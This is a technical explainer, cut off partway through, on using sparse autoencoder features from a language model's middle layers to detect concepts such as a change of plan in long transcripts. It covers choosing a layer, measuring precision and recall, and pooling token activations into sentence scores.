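# Using sparse autoencoder features from a middle transformer layer to detect meaning in long text

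## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and how it can serve as a detector

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can interpret. Each part is a *feature*, and the full set that one SAE has learned is its *dictionary*. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) lists monitoring a network for the activation of a chosen feature among the possible uses of a good dictionary. For example, someone with a thousand-page transcript may want to find every place where a speaker changes a plan, and no list of words will find them all. A program could instead run the transcript through the language model and record where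 a feature for that meaning becomes active. This works only if the model represents that meaning and some feature tracks it.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. A layer has two components. Attention carries information from one token to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither component overwrites the vector: each computes an output and adds it to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state after layer ℓ as a running sum:

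$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, and $\text{Attn}_k$ and $\text{MLP}_k$ are what the two components of layer *k* add. The running total is the *residual stream*.

Attention mixes in context, so the vector at a token describes more than that token. For example, the vector at "another" in "try another" can hold information about the blocked road mentioned earlier in the sentence. These models pass information only forward, so the vector at the first word of a sentence contains nothing about how the sentence ends. A meaning that becomes clear in the final clause can therefore show up only in the vectors from that clause onwards.

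The individual numbers in these vectors are hard to interpret. In a small language model, Bricken and colleagues found a single neuron (one unit inside the MLP) that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Individual coordinates of the residual stream are even harder to interpret. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that nothing in the architecture makes these coordinates special, since one could rotate the whole space, which changes the coordinates, and adjust the weights so that the model's outputs stay the same.

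The usual explanation for mixed neurons is *superposition*. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost, but not exactly, at right angles, and a high-dimensional space has room for an enormous number of such directions. Because the angles are not exact, one active feature looks like slight activity in others, and this interference stays manageable only while few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks trained on synthetic data, but it is still a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and neurons can respond to mixtures for other reasons.

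### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE is an attempt to recover such directions from the vectors alone, without anyone telling it which concepts to look for. It has an encoder, which turns a residual stream vector into feature activations, and a decoder, which turns the activations back into a vector:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

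The input *x* is the vector of *d* numbers at one token. The output $f(x)$ is a list of *m* activations, one per feature, with *m* usually several times larger than *d*. Row *i* of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction that feature *i* reads from the residual stream, and column *i* of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it writes back. The vectors $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned offsets. The function σ keeps activations from going below zero. Its simplest form, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The vector $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of *x*.

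Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to lower a loss, averaged over a large number of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of all the activations, $\lVert f(x) \rVert_1$, weighted by λ. Researchers usually fix the length of each decoder column at 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without increasing sparsity, by shrinking every activation and lengthening the columns to compensate.

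In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open language model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream. Each dictionary has 65,536 features, of which 128, or about one in five hundred, are active on an average input.

An example with three dimensions and four features is small enough to work out by hand. Each feature's encoder direction is the same as its decoder direction, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is zero. The vector *x* = (3, 1.2, 1.6) is 3 times the first direction in the table plus 2 times the second.

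| Feature | Direction | *x* · direction | ReLU, offset 0 | ReLU, offset −1 | Cut-off at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |

Four directions cannot all be at right angles in three dimensions, and feature 4 gets a value of 0.84 from interference although it was not used to make *x*. With plain ReLU it counts as active, which is a false alarm. An encoder offset of −1 sets feature 4 to zero and leaves two active features, but it also lowers each true activation by 1. The reconstruction is then 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, 0.6, 0.8), the squared error is 1 + 0.36 + 0.64 = 2, and with λ = 0.1 the loss is 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.3. In the last column, a cut-off sets every value below 1 to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so the two features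 reconstruct *x* exactly.

SAEs in current use differ mainly in how they keep the number of active features small:

- **L1**, the penalty in the loss above, charges for the total size of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero and shrinks the survivors.
- **TopK** keeps the *k* largest activations at each token and zeroes the others, the rule that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used on GPT-4.
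- **BatchTopK**, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the *n* × *k* largest activations across a batch of *n* tokens during training, so that some tokens get more features than others, and switches to a single fixed threshold afterwards.
- **JumpReLU** gives each feature its own learned cut-off, as in the last column of the table, and Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train it with a penalty on the number of active features instead of their size.

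The choice of activation function affects detection. Under TopK, a feature's activation at a token depends on the other features there, so the same pre-activation value can be kept in a plain sentence but set to zero in one where *k* other features are stronger. With JumpReLU, or with BatchTopK after training, a feature's activation doesn't depend on how strong the others are.

### From a feature to a detector

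A feature gives one activation value per token, but a person searching a document wants a yes or no for each sentence. A *detector* therefore combines a feature, a rule that turns its activations over a sentence into one score, and a threshold above which the sentence counts as a match. The user sets this threshold, which is separate from any cut-off inside the SAE. One common scoring rule takes the highest activation at any token, as Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, do for whole texts. The detector uses only the encoder of the SAE, while the decoder is used in training and in experiments that alter the model.

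We can measure how well a detector works by its *precision*, the share of flagged sentences that express the concept, and its *recall*, the share of sentences expressing the concept that it flags. Suppose 50 of a document's 10,000 sentences revise a plan, and a detector flags 200 sentences, including 40 of those 50. Its recall is 40/50, or 80 per cent. Its precision is 40/200, or 20 per cent, even though it wrongly flagged only 160 of the 9,950 other sentences, about 1.6 per cent. Most concepts are rare in long texts, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false matches than true ones.

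Precision can differ depending on whether it is measured for a feature's explanation or for the feature as a detector. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored highly under an automated method because it covers every case in which the feature is active, but it also covers many in which the feature is inactive. As an account of the feature, "stop" therefore has good recall and poor precision. Anyone who trusts this explanation and uses the feature to find the word "stop" will get good precision and poor recall, because nearly every hit is right but most instances are missing.

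Feature absorption can also reduce recall, in a way that is harder to notice. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that doesn't activate on the token "short", because a more specific feature for "short" includes part of its direction. A general feature for changes of plan could likewise miss a common sort of change if the dictionary has a narrower feature for it.

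### A feature for the revision of a plan

Suppose a feature is meant to detect when someone revises a plan, deciding to do something other than what they had intended. Wang and colleagues give two examples that show why the word "wait" is not a reliable sign of this. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" revises a plan without using the word, while "Please wait by the entrance" uses it although nobody changes their mind.

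Models that reason in writing often write "Wait" when they change course. The word is a *cue*, something that often accompanies the concept without being the concept. A feature that responds only to the word misses the first sentence, which lowers recall, and flags the second, which lowers precision. But the same feature looks excellent on a collection where most revisions come with a "wait" and most other sentences lack one. Its top examples would all be real changes of plan, and a reader going through them would probably label it "revising a plan".

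Ma and colleagues set three conditions for calling a feature a genuine reasoning feature, and these apply with little change to a feature meant to detect plan revision. The feature should be much more active on text that revises a plan than on other text. It should activate little, if at all, on text that merely contains phrases typical of plan revision. Its activation should also stay about the same when someone rewords the passage but keeps its content.

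### Why training does not guarantee a feature for meaning

The training loss doesn't reward a feature for meeting those conditions. Training reduces the error in reconstructing each token's vector from a few active features. That vector encodes spelling, grammar and formatting as well as the passage's subject, and all of these count towards the error. Wang and colleagues argue that wording and layout therefore take up some of the few active features that could otherwise represent meaning, so they train dictionaries on averaged passages instead of single tokens. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token could reconstruct every vector perfectly and have no interesting structure. A good reconstruction score is thus weak evidence about any particular feature.

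Ma and colleagues also argue that sparsity actively favours cues. They model the vector of a reasoning passage as the sum of a fixed direction of strength *a*, which represents a recurring word such as "wait", and a varied part of strength *b*, which spreads at random over many further directions and represents the different ways of phrasing the same thought. They assume the SAE has a perfect dictionary, with one feature for each direction. The L1 penalty reduces the size of every coordinate by λ/2 and sets any coordinate smaller than that to zero. The cue survives because it is concentrated in a single coordinate. The varied part is spread over many coordinates, with a typical size of *b* divided by the square root of the number of directions, so most of it is set to zero.

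For example, with *a* = *b* = 1 and λ = 0.4, the cue's activation drops from 1 to 0.8. In contrast, a bound that Ma and colleagues prove limits the SAE to keeping, on average, at most about 5 per cent of the varied part's squared length when there are 100 directions, and less than 0.01 per cent when there are 400. They prove a similar result for TopK.

The theorem's reach is limited by its assumption that the passages have nothing in common except the cue. If the language model also has a direction that all revisions of a plan share, however they are worded, then that direction is as stable as the word "wait" and the same arithmetic preserves it. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as a motive for their experiments, not as a description of how SAEs train. Shared directions of this sort do seem to exist for some concepts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024)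 found features in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to the same concept across languages and in images. Testing is needed to find out whether a given dictionary has such a direction for the revision of a plan.

Building a detector starts with choosing a layer, usually near the middle of the model, and an SAE trained on it. The next steps are to run the text through the model and the SAE, combine each feature's activations into sentence scores, put the scores on a common scale using ordinary background text, and set a threshold. After that comes searching the SAE's dictionary for features that might mark the concept and checking their labels against what activates them. The last step is to test the candidates on sentences whose wording is a poor guide to their meaning, and to check whether a simpler method works as well.

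## Choosing the layer, and the case for the middle

Researchers usually train an SAE on the vectors from a single layer, so choosing a layer also means choosing a dictionary of features. The usual choice for detecting meaning is a layer about 40 to 60 per cent of the way through the model. The argument for a middle layer starts with what happens in the first and last layers.

### The two ends of the model

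Before the first layer, the model looks up each token's vector in its *embedding* matrix, which has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, so the vector contains nothing about the surrounding words. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an *unembedding* matrix to get a score, or *logit*, for every token that could come next. A higher logit means that token is more likely to come next.

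The word "another" in the sentence about the blocked route starts with the same vector as in "another cup of tea". By the last layer, the vector has to give high logits to continuations such as "road" or a full stop. Any representation of the change of plan has to form between these points, and it may fade as later layers prepare the next token. The layers in between should therefore depend least on the exact identity of the current or next token.

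This argument has two gaps. Layers add to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, so information about the input token can last well into the middle layers. And a layer that depends little on particular tokens might mostly represent grammar or formatting, which are no more useful than spelling for finding changes of plan.

### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues trained the three best-known middle-layer dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic hasn't published which layer they used or how many layers the model has. They chose the middle layer because they expected it to contain interesting, abstract features. Their other reasons are for using the residual stream instead of the MLPs. Its vectors are smaller, so training takes less compute. Using the residual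 stream should also help with *cross-layer superposition*, where a model spreads one feature over the outputs of several layers, because the residual stream adds those outputs together.

They did find abstract features. One feature is active on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they ran the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article through the model in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature in each language. It is also active on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Another feature is active on code with security flaws, on abstract discussion of such flaws, and on images of people getting past security measures.

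A feature for errors in code allows a more direct comparison of meaning with wording. It is active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, and on a division by zero, which involves no misspelling. It is inactive when "rihgt" appears in an English sentence about walking directions. A detector for the misspelling alone would be active on the English sentence and inactive on the division by zero.

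These examples show that a middle layer can have features for meaning, but not that it has more of them than other layers, because Templeton and colleagues report no systematic comparison across depth. The same dictionaries also contain many low-level features, including some that are active at a given position in a list regardless of the item. For the prompt 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels', a feature for sadness was one of the two with the largest effect on the model's answer. But a feature for "be" in phrases like "want to be" and a feature for the word "alone" had the second and third highest average activation, excluding features for the start of the text.

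On some other prompts, the features with the largest effects mostly concerned the input or the output. Templeton and colleagues suspect that the relevant computation in those cases happened before or after the middle layer, and they mention preliminary results from dictionaries at other depths that support this.

The checks in *Scaling Monosemanticity* are better evidence of precision than of recall. The researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 activating texts matched the description of each of four hand-picked features, on a scale from 0 to 3. Strong activations matched consistently and weak ones less so. Recall depends on how reliably a feature activates whenever its concept is present. The researchers had more trouble measuring this and left it to later work.

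Coverage depended heavily on the size of the dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them, even in the largest dictionary. They estimate that a dictionary would need around a billion working features to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Larger dictionaries also split concepts into more features. The smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two and the largest had eleven. If a search at some layer finds no feature for changes of plan, the dictionary may be too small, or it may have divided the concept among several features.

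### How far features depend on particular tokens

Ma and colleagues measured token dependence directly. Their *token concentration ratio* is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on the 30 tokens that activate it most. They rank tokens by mean activation, so we can write the ratio for feature *i* as

$$C_i = \frac{\sum_{t \in T_{30}} A_i(t)}{\sum_t A_i(t)}$$

Here $A_i(t)$ is the feature's activation summed over every occurrence of token *t*, and $T_{30}$ is the set of 30 tokens with the highest mean activation. They also report the *entropy* of the activations, which measures how evenly they spread over different tokens. With $p_i(t)$ for the share of the total that falls on token *t*, and *V* for the number of distinct tokens, the usual normalised form is

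$$H_i = -\frac{1}{\log V} \sum_t p_i(t) \log p_i(t)$$

This is 0 if all the activation falls on one token and 1 if it is spread evenly over all of them.

For example, in a corpus of 300 distinct tokens that occur equally often, a feature that spreads its activation evenly across them has a concentration of 30/300, or 0.10, and an entropy of 1. A feature with 70 per cent of its activation on "wait" and the rest spread evenly over the other 299 has a concentration of about 0.73 and an entropy of about 0.41.

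Ma and colleagues computed both measures at every layer of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, an open model from Google with 34 layers, using worked solutions to mathematics problems as the text. Features in the middle layers had lower concentration and higher entropy than those in early or late layers. The researchers report similar trends in the other models they studied.

They give exact figures for the 100 features per layer that best separated reasoning from other text. The figures cover three layers of Gemma-3-4B and three of the 48-layer Gemma-3-12B, on both the mathematics solutions and a second collection of reasoned answers to general questions.

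| Model | Layer, of total | Depth | Mean concentration, mathematics | Mean concentration, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 17 of 34 | 50% | 0.402 | 0.639 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22 of 34 | 65% | 0.539 | 0.690 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27 of 34 | 79% | 0.528 | 0.674 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 17 of 48 | 35% | 0.529 | 0.641 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22 of 48 | 46% | 0.461 | 0.622 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 27 of 48 | 56% | 0.521 | 0.714 |

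In both models and on both collections, the layer nearest half depth has the lowest concentration. This fits the case for the middle, although some of the gaps are small. The choice of text mattered more than the choice of layer. Within each model, switching collections at any one layer changed the mean by more than switching between any two of the three layers on the same collection. A concentration figure from one corpus is therefore a poor guide to the figure for another.

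A feature can also have low concentration without tracking meaning. Templeton and colleagues' features for list positions would probably score low, because almost any word can appear in a list. A good feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, however, might score high, because people use few words to name it. Ranking by mean activation can also hide a cue. If a feature is moderately active on every "wait" but more strongly active on 30 rare words, "wait" drops out of the top 30 and the ratio can come out low. When Ma and colleagues tested the features they had selected from these same layers, most still responded to cues.

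### Features that line up with the vocabulary

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, approached the question without running any text. They compared each feature's directions with the model's own embedding and unembedding matrices:

$$s_i^{\text{in}} = E\,w_i^{\text{enc}} \qquad\qquad s_i^{\text{out}} = U\,\text{norm}(w_i^{\text{dec}})$$

Here $w_i^{\text{enc}}$ and $w_i^{\text{dec}}$ are the read and write directions of feature *i*. *E* and *U* are the embedding and unembedding matrices, each with one row per token in the vocabulary, and "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before the unembedding. Both $s_i^{\text{in}}$ and $s_i^{\text{out}}$ contain one score per token. High scores in $s_i^{\text{in}}$ mark input tokens that tend to activate the feature, and high scores in $s_i^{\text{out}}$ mark tokens that the feature makes more likely to come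 next.

Liu and Deng call a feature "semantic" if its scores pick out a coherent cluster of tokens. The ten highest-scoring tokens must have similar spellings, as "http" and "HTTPS" do, and similar embeddings, and the scores must be concentrated on few tokens. "Token-aligned" would be a clearer name, because someone looking for meaning in long text would use "semantic" in almost the opposite sense. A feature for "trust", "Trust" and "distrust" meets their definition, but a feature for changes of plan in any wording would probably fail, because no small cluster of tokens stands for it.

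In the open models Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) and Gemma-2-9B (42 layers), about a quarter of features were token-aligned on the output side, averaged over all layers. The share was high in the first layers, lower in the middle and high again towards the end. Results on the input side were much the same, because these models use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, and their features read and write in similar directions.

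Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer open model from Meta, has separate input and output embedding matrices, and features align with them at different depths. Input alignment is very high in the first layers and becomes negligible after about a third of the model. Output alignment starts near zero and climbs to over 50 per cent at the last layer. The two curves cross at layer 11, at 34 per cent depth, where each is below 1 per cent. By this measure, the features least tied to tokens are somewhat before the middle of the model.

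The pass mark for each test is a judgement. Liu and Deng set their output-side pass marks at the median values from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and applied them to every other layer. Moving the pass marks moderately up or down changed the pattern over depth little. To check that the alignment has real effects, they set token-aligned features to zero. This changed the logit of a feature's top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for similar features without alignment.

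However, the input-side results are weaker evidence about middle layers than they seem, because the test compares a feature with the starting vectors of tokens. By the middle of the model, many layers have added to those vectors, and the direction for "wait" may be quite unlike its embedding. A feature that responds only to the word "wait" could therefore fail the test for input alignment. Claude 3 Sonnet's middle-layer feature for the word "alone" shows that single-word features do exist at that depth.

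Liu and Deng also calculated how strongly each feature's write direction would affect the *queries* and *keys* in the next layer's attention components. The match between a token's query and an earlier token's key determines how much information flows from the earlier token to the later one. The effect was strongest around the middle in all three models, although in Llama-3.1-8B the average scores were mostly negative and only their size peaked there. This suggests that middle-layer features have more influence on which words a model combines, which matters for any meaning that no single word expresses. But a strong effect on attention doesn't show that a feature represents meaning, since a feature for commas could have one too.

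### Evidence from embeddings and from several languages

Other research has looked for the layer that gives the best *embedding* of a text, a vector that represents a whole sentence or document. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compared the layers of three models on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, a large collection of tasks such as classifying and grouping texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, by 2 to 16 per cent on average, and the best layer was often near mid-depth. The paper suggests that intermediate layers keep enough information about the text while discarding low-level noise.

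Results from methods that put the text inside a prompt favour later layers. *ReverseEOL* (2026) tested two such methods on three open models with about 7 billion parameters each, measuring how well the vectors matched people's ratings of sentence similarity. The last layer was again not the best, but the second-to-last was the best or very close to it. The difference may come from the prompt. One of the methods, PromptEOL, prompts the model to express the sentence in one word and uses the vector at the end of the prompt. Preparing the next token then means summarising the sentence, so late layers should do well. A detector that reads ordinary text has no such prompt, so its setting is closer to that of *Layer by Layer*.

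An embedding uses every number in the vector, while a detector uses one feature. A layer could be excellent for embeddings because it spreads information about plans over hundreds of features, none of which would work as a detector on its own.

Evidence from multilingual text is mixed. If a layer represents meaning, it should represent the same meaning similarly in different languages. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) tested text in 15 languages, using dictionaries for all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. Of about two million features, they identified 540 as specific to one language, mostly in the middle to late layers. Features shared by two to eight languages were distributed similarly. Those shared by nine or more were mostly in the early to middle layers, which would favour a layer at or before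 the middle.

But they trained their dictionaries on MLP outputs, not the residual stream. They also kept only *dense features*, here meaning those active on more than 10 per cent of tokens in at least one language. A feature for changes of plan would be far too rare to qualify, so the result mostly describes general properties of text.

Studies of whole vectors put the peak later. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), which compares language models with brain activity, describes earlier research on multilingual models in which the correlation between languages rose until about three-quarters of the way through the model and then fell. The two results need not conflict, because a vector can become more similar across languages even when few of the additions at that depth are dense features common to all of them. But together they leave a wide range of candidate layers, from the early ones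 to about 75 per cent depth.

### Evidence for other depths

Some kinds of meaning may need deeper layers. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) says earlier research on "concept depth" found that shallow layers are enough for simple tasks, while complex abstractions need deeper ones. A change of plan involves an earlier intention, an obstacle and a new decision, so it could well count as complex.

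Features for discourse and style also appear in late layers. Andrylie and colleagues show two English features from the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B. One is labeled as conversational fragments, filler words and discourse markers, and the other as structural elements of formal or factual writing. These are only two features, a language model wrote their labels, and both come from a search for signs of English in general. Still, they suggest that a search for conversational tone shouldn't be limited to the middle layers.

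In GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019, middle-layer features may be mostly syntactic. *Untangling an AI model's semantic associations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested sparse autoencoder features from layers 6, 8, 10 and 11 on 70 synthetic texts in seven categories, such as Python code and formal prose. At every layer, each category had a feature that was more active on it than on the others. But the mathematics feature was active on symbols such as + and = wherever they occurred, and the Python feature was active on closing brackets and keywords. Categories with no obvious surface markers, such as formal prose, scored low at every layer.

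This is weak evidence because the post has no results for the first half of the model, and LessWrong attached an automatic rejection notice to it under its policy against work that relies on language models. The post also considered only the five features with the highest peaks in each category, which may favour features for conspicuous symbols. Still, it suggests that the middle layer of a small model may not offer what the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet does.

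### Why the exact layer matters less than it seems

Because each layer adds to the vector it receives, neighbouring layers have similar vectors. Suppose a vector has length 1 and each layer adds something of length 0.2 at right angles to everything already there. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity between the original vector and the result is 0.98 after one layer, 0.91 after five and 0.78 after sixteen. Real additions vary in size and direction, but the example shows why layers 20 and 21 should give more similar results than layers 8 and 24.

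Two layers with very similar vectors may not both have the feature one wants. A rare meaning may make up only a small part of the vector, so a layer can add or remove it without changing the total much. Separate training runs can also divide the same information into different features, and feature 5,000 at layer 20 usually has nothing to do with feature 5,000 at layer 21. A *multilayer SAE*, a single SAE trained on the vectors of many layers, gives each feature the same number at every layer, so a user can see where in the model it becomes active. But most users have to work with whatever SAEs already exist for their model.

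The main studies have mostly used layers between the middle and about 80 per cent depth, as the next table shows. Depth is the layer number divided by the total number of layers.

| Study | Model | Layers, of total | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Not disclosed | About 50% |
| Ma and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | 17, 22 and 27 of 34 | 50%, 65%, 79% |
| Ma and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B | 17, 22 and 27 of 48 | 35%, 46%, 56% |
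| Ma and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 19 of 32 | 59% |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 16 of 32 | 50% |
| Ma and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 21 of 42 | 50% |
| Ma and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 13 of 26 | 50% |
| Liu and Deng | Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B | All | Whole model |
| Andrylie and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B (MLP outputs) | All 16 | Whole model |
| *Untangling an AI model's semantic associations* | GPT-2 Small | 6, 8, 10 and 11 of 12 | 50%, 67%, 83%, 92% |

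The same layer number can refer to different relative depths in different models. Layer 27 is near the middle of Gemma-3-12B but well past the middle of Gemma-3-4B. Many programs also count layers from zero, and some put the starting vectors first in their list of outputs, which shifts every layer's index by one. An SAE will run on vectors from the wrong layer without an error message, so it's worth checking that it reconstructs the vectors about as well as its makers reported.

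### Choosing a layer on one's own data

The evidence makes the middle a sensible starting point, but it doesn't settle which layer is best for a given concept. *Contrastive Prompting Enhances Sentence Embeddings in LLMs through Inference-Time Steering* (2025) recommends choosing the layer for sentence embeddings on a validation set, meaning labelled examples kept aside for such decisions, and notes that this takes little computation. The same approach works for detectors:

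1. Pick three layers at about 25, 50 and 75 per cent depth, such as layers 8, 16 and 24 of a 32-layer model. Use dictionaries of the same type, size and sparsity if possible, since otherwise a difference between dictionaries can look like a difference between layers.
2. Label a few hundred sentences for the concept and divide them into three sets. Include sentences that express the concept without its usual cues, and sentences that contain the cues without the concept.
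3. At each layer, use the first set to find the best feature and set its threshold. Each layer needs its own threshold, because the scale of activations can change with depth. In the GPT-2 Small post, the highest activation rose from about 13 at layer 6 to about 37 at layer 11.
4. Compute each chosen feature's token concentration on ordinary text of the kind to be searched.
5. Compare precision and recall on the second set, and choose a layer.
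6. Measure the chosen detector once on the third set. The best of three results on the second set is likely to be somewhat flattering, because luck helps to decide which layer wins.

Detection results should decide which layer to use, but a feature with most of its activation on a few tokens is a warning sign. If a feature at 75 per cent depth finds slightly more changes of plan than one at 50 per cent, but has most of its activation on "wait" and "actually", the most likely explanation is that the labelled set has too few changes of plan without those words. It is safer to add more examples without them and repeat the comparison than to accept the higher score.

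A small difference between layers may be due to chance. Suppose the second set contains 50 changes of plan, and one layer's detector finds 40 while another's finds 36, so recall is 80 per cent against 72. Suppose also that the 40 include all 36 that the other detector found. If the two detectors were equally good, all four differences would still favour the same detector one time in eight.

When two layers perform about equally well, the earlier one requires less computation because the program can stop running the model there. A detector at half depth needs only about half of the layer computations, which saves a lot of computation on a thousand-page transcript. If one of the three depths is clearly better, a few layers on either side of it may be worth trying. If all three do badly, a larger dictionary or a combination of several features is a better next step than testing every remaining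 layer.

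## Turning token activations into a sentence score

For a given layer and SAE, a feature's score for a sentence depends on how much text the model reads at once and on the *pooling* rule, which combines the feature's activations over the sentence's tokens.

### Reading a sentence in its document or alone

Attention mixes earlier text into each token's activations, so the same sentence can activate different features in different contexts. "They took the coast road" describes a journey on its own, but a change of plan after "They meant to cross the pass, but snow had closed it". A feature for changes of plan could be active only in the second case.

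Some features seem to need this context. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested how reliably features respond to texts similar to the ones that activate them. The researchers tested only features that stayed active when they shortened the original text, and they warn that this may have favoured simpler features that don't depend on longer contexts. Even so, many interpretable features often failed to activate on similar texts.

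Context can also cause a match in the wrong sentence. A feature that becomes active at "snow had closed it" may stay active for several tokens, so the program counts the next sentence as a match too. The same sentence can get different scores in different parts of a document. Running the model on each sentence alone avoids both problems and makes it easier to compare a sentence with a reworded version.

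For a transcript, giving the model the earlier text is the better default, because recognizing a change of plan often depends on something said earlier. The people who label the test sentences should then see the same earlier text as the model. Otherwise they may label "They took the coast road" as an ordinary journey, and a correct match would count as a false alarm.

### Windows and long contexts

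A thousand-page transcript may contain half a million tokens, more than many models accept at once, so the program has to split it into windows. If the windows don't overlap, the first sentence of each one loses its context. One solution is to use windows of 1,024 tokens, move forward 768 tokens at a time, and keep scores only for the new tokens. Every sentence after the first window then has at least 256 tokens of earlier text, and the model processes about a third more tokens than it would without overlap. Windows should begin and end between sentences, so the exact lengths will vary slightly.

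The SAE may limit windows to fewer tokens than the model can handle. Gao and colleagues trained theirs on text only 64 tokens long. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept every text under 2,048 tokens because the service that ran their SAE accepted no more.

The most direct evidence on longer text comes from *Llama Scope* (2024), which trained a collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B on sequences of 1,024 tokens and tested them on 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens of those documents, the reconstruction error was 12 per cent higher than on the training data, and the average number of active features per token rose from 50 to 55. The decline in performance levelled off at around 8,192 tokens.

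That is a small loss, but both figures are averages over all features. A rare feature for changes of plan could become much less reliable without affecting either figure. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains SAEs that learn a coefficient for each feature, describing how far its activity persists from token to token. Increasing the training length from 32 to 512 tokens raised the median coefficient only from 0.122 to 0.151. This is indirect evidence that short training texts may be enough to learn longer-lasting features, although the model was small (Pythia-160M, layer 8 of 12) and the experiment stopped at 512 tokens.

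Users can test their own SAE by placing the same labelled sentences after 200 tokens of unrelated text and again after 3,000. If a feature's scores drop sharply after 3,000 tokens, the window is too long for that feature.

### The first token

Many models expect a special marker at the start of a text, and the vector there is unusual. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes how certain tokens acquire enormous values in a few coordinates. The rescaling before each attention component then makes their vectors nearly identical, which erases most of the information specific to each token. Other tokens attend heavily to these positions, which researchers call *attention sinks*. They usually occur at the first token.

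SAE training often excludes special tokens. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, left out the markers for the beginning and end of a text and the padding that makes texts equally long. An SAE's activations at positions excluded from its training are unreliable, so the pooling rule should ignore them.

The input should still include the beginning marker. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found that if a model was trained with the marker always in first position, removing it later also removes the sink, which the model relies on. A model trained without a marker forms a slightly weaker sink at whatever token comes first. If such a model is given each sentence separately, the sink affects the first word of every sentence. The program can ignore that word's activation or put the same short text before each sentence.

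### Five pooling rules

Let $a_1, \dots, a_n$ be one feature's activations on a sentence of *n* tokens. The common pooling rules are the maximum, the sum, the mean, the share of active tokens, and the activation at the last token:

$$s_{\max} = \max_t a_t \qquad s_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} a_t \qquad s_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} a_t$$

$$s_{\text{share}} = \frac{\text{number of tokens with } a_t > 0}{n} \qquad s_{\text{last}} = a_n$$

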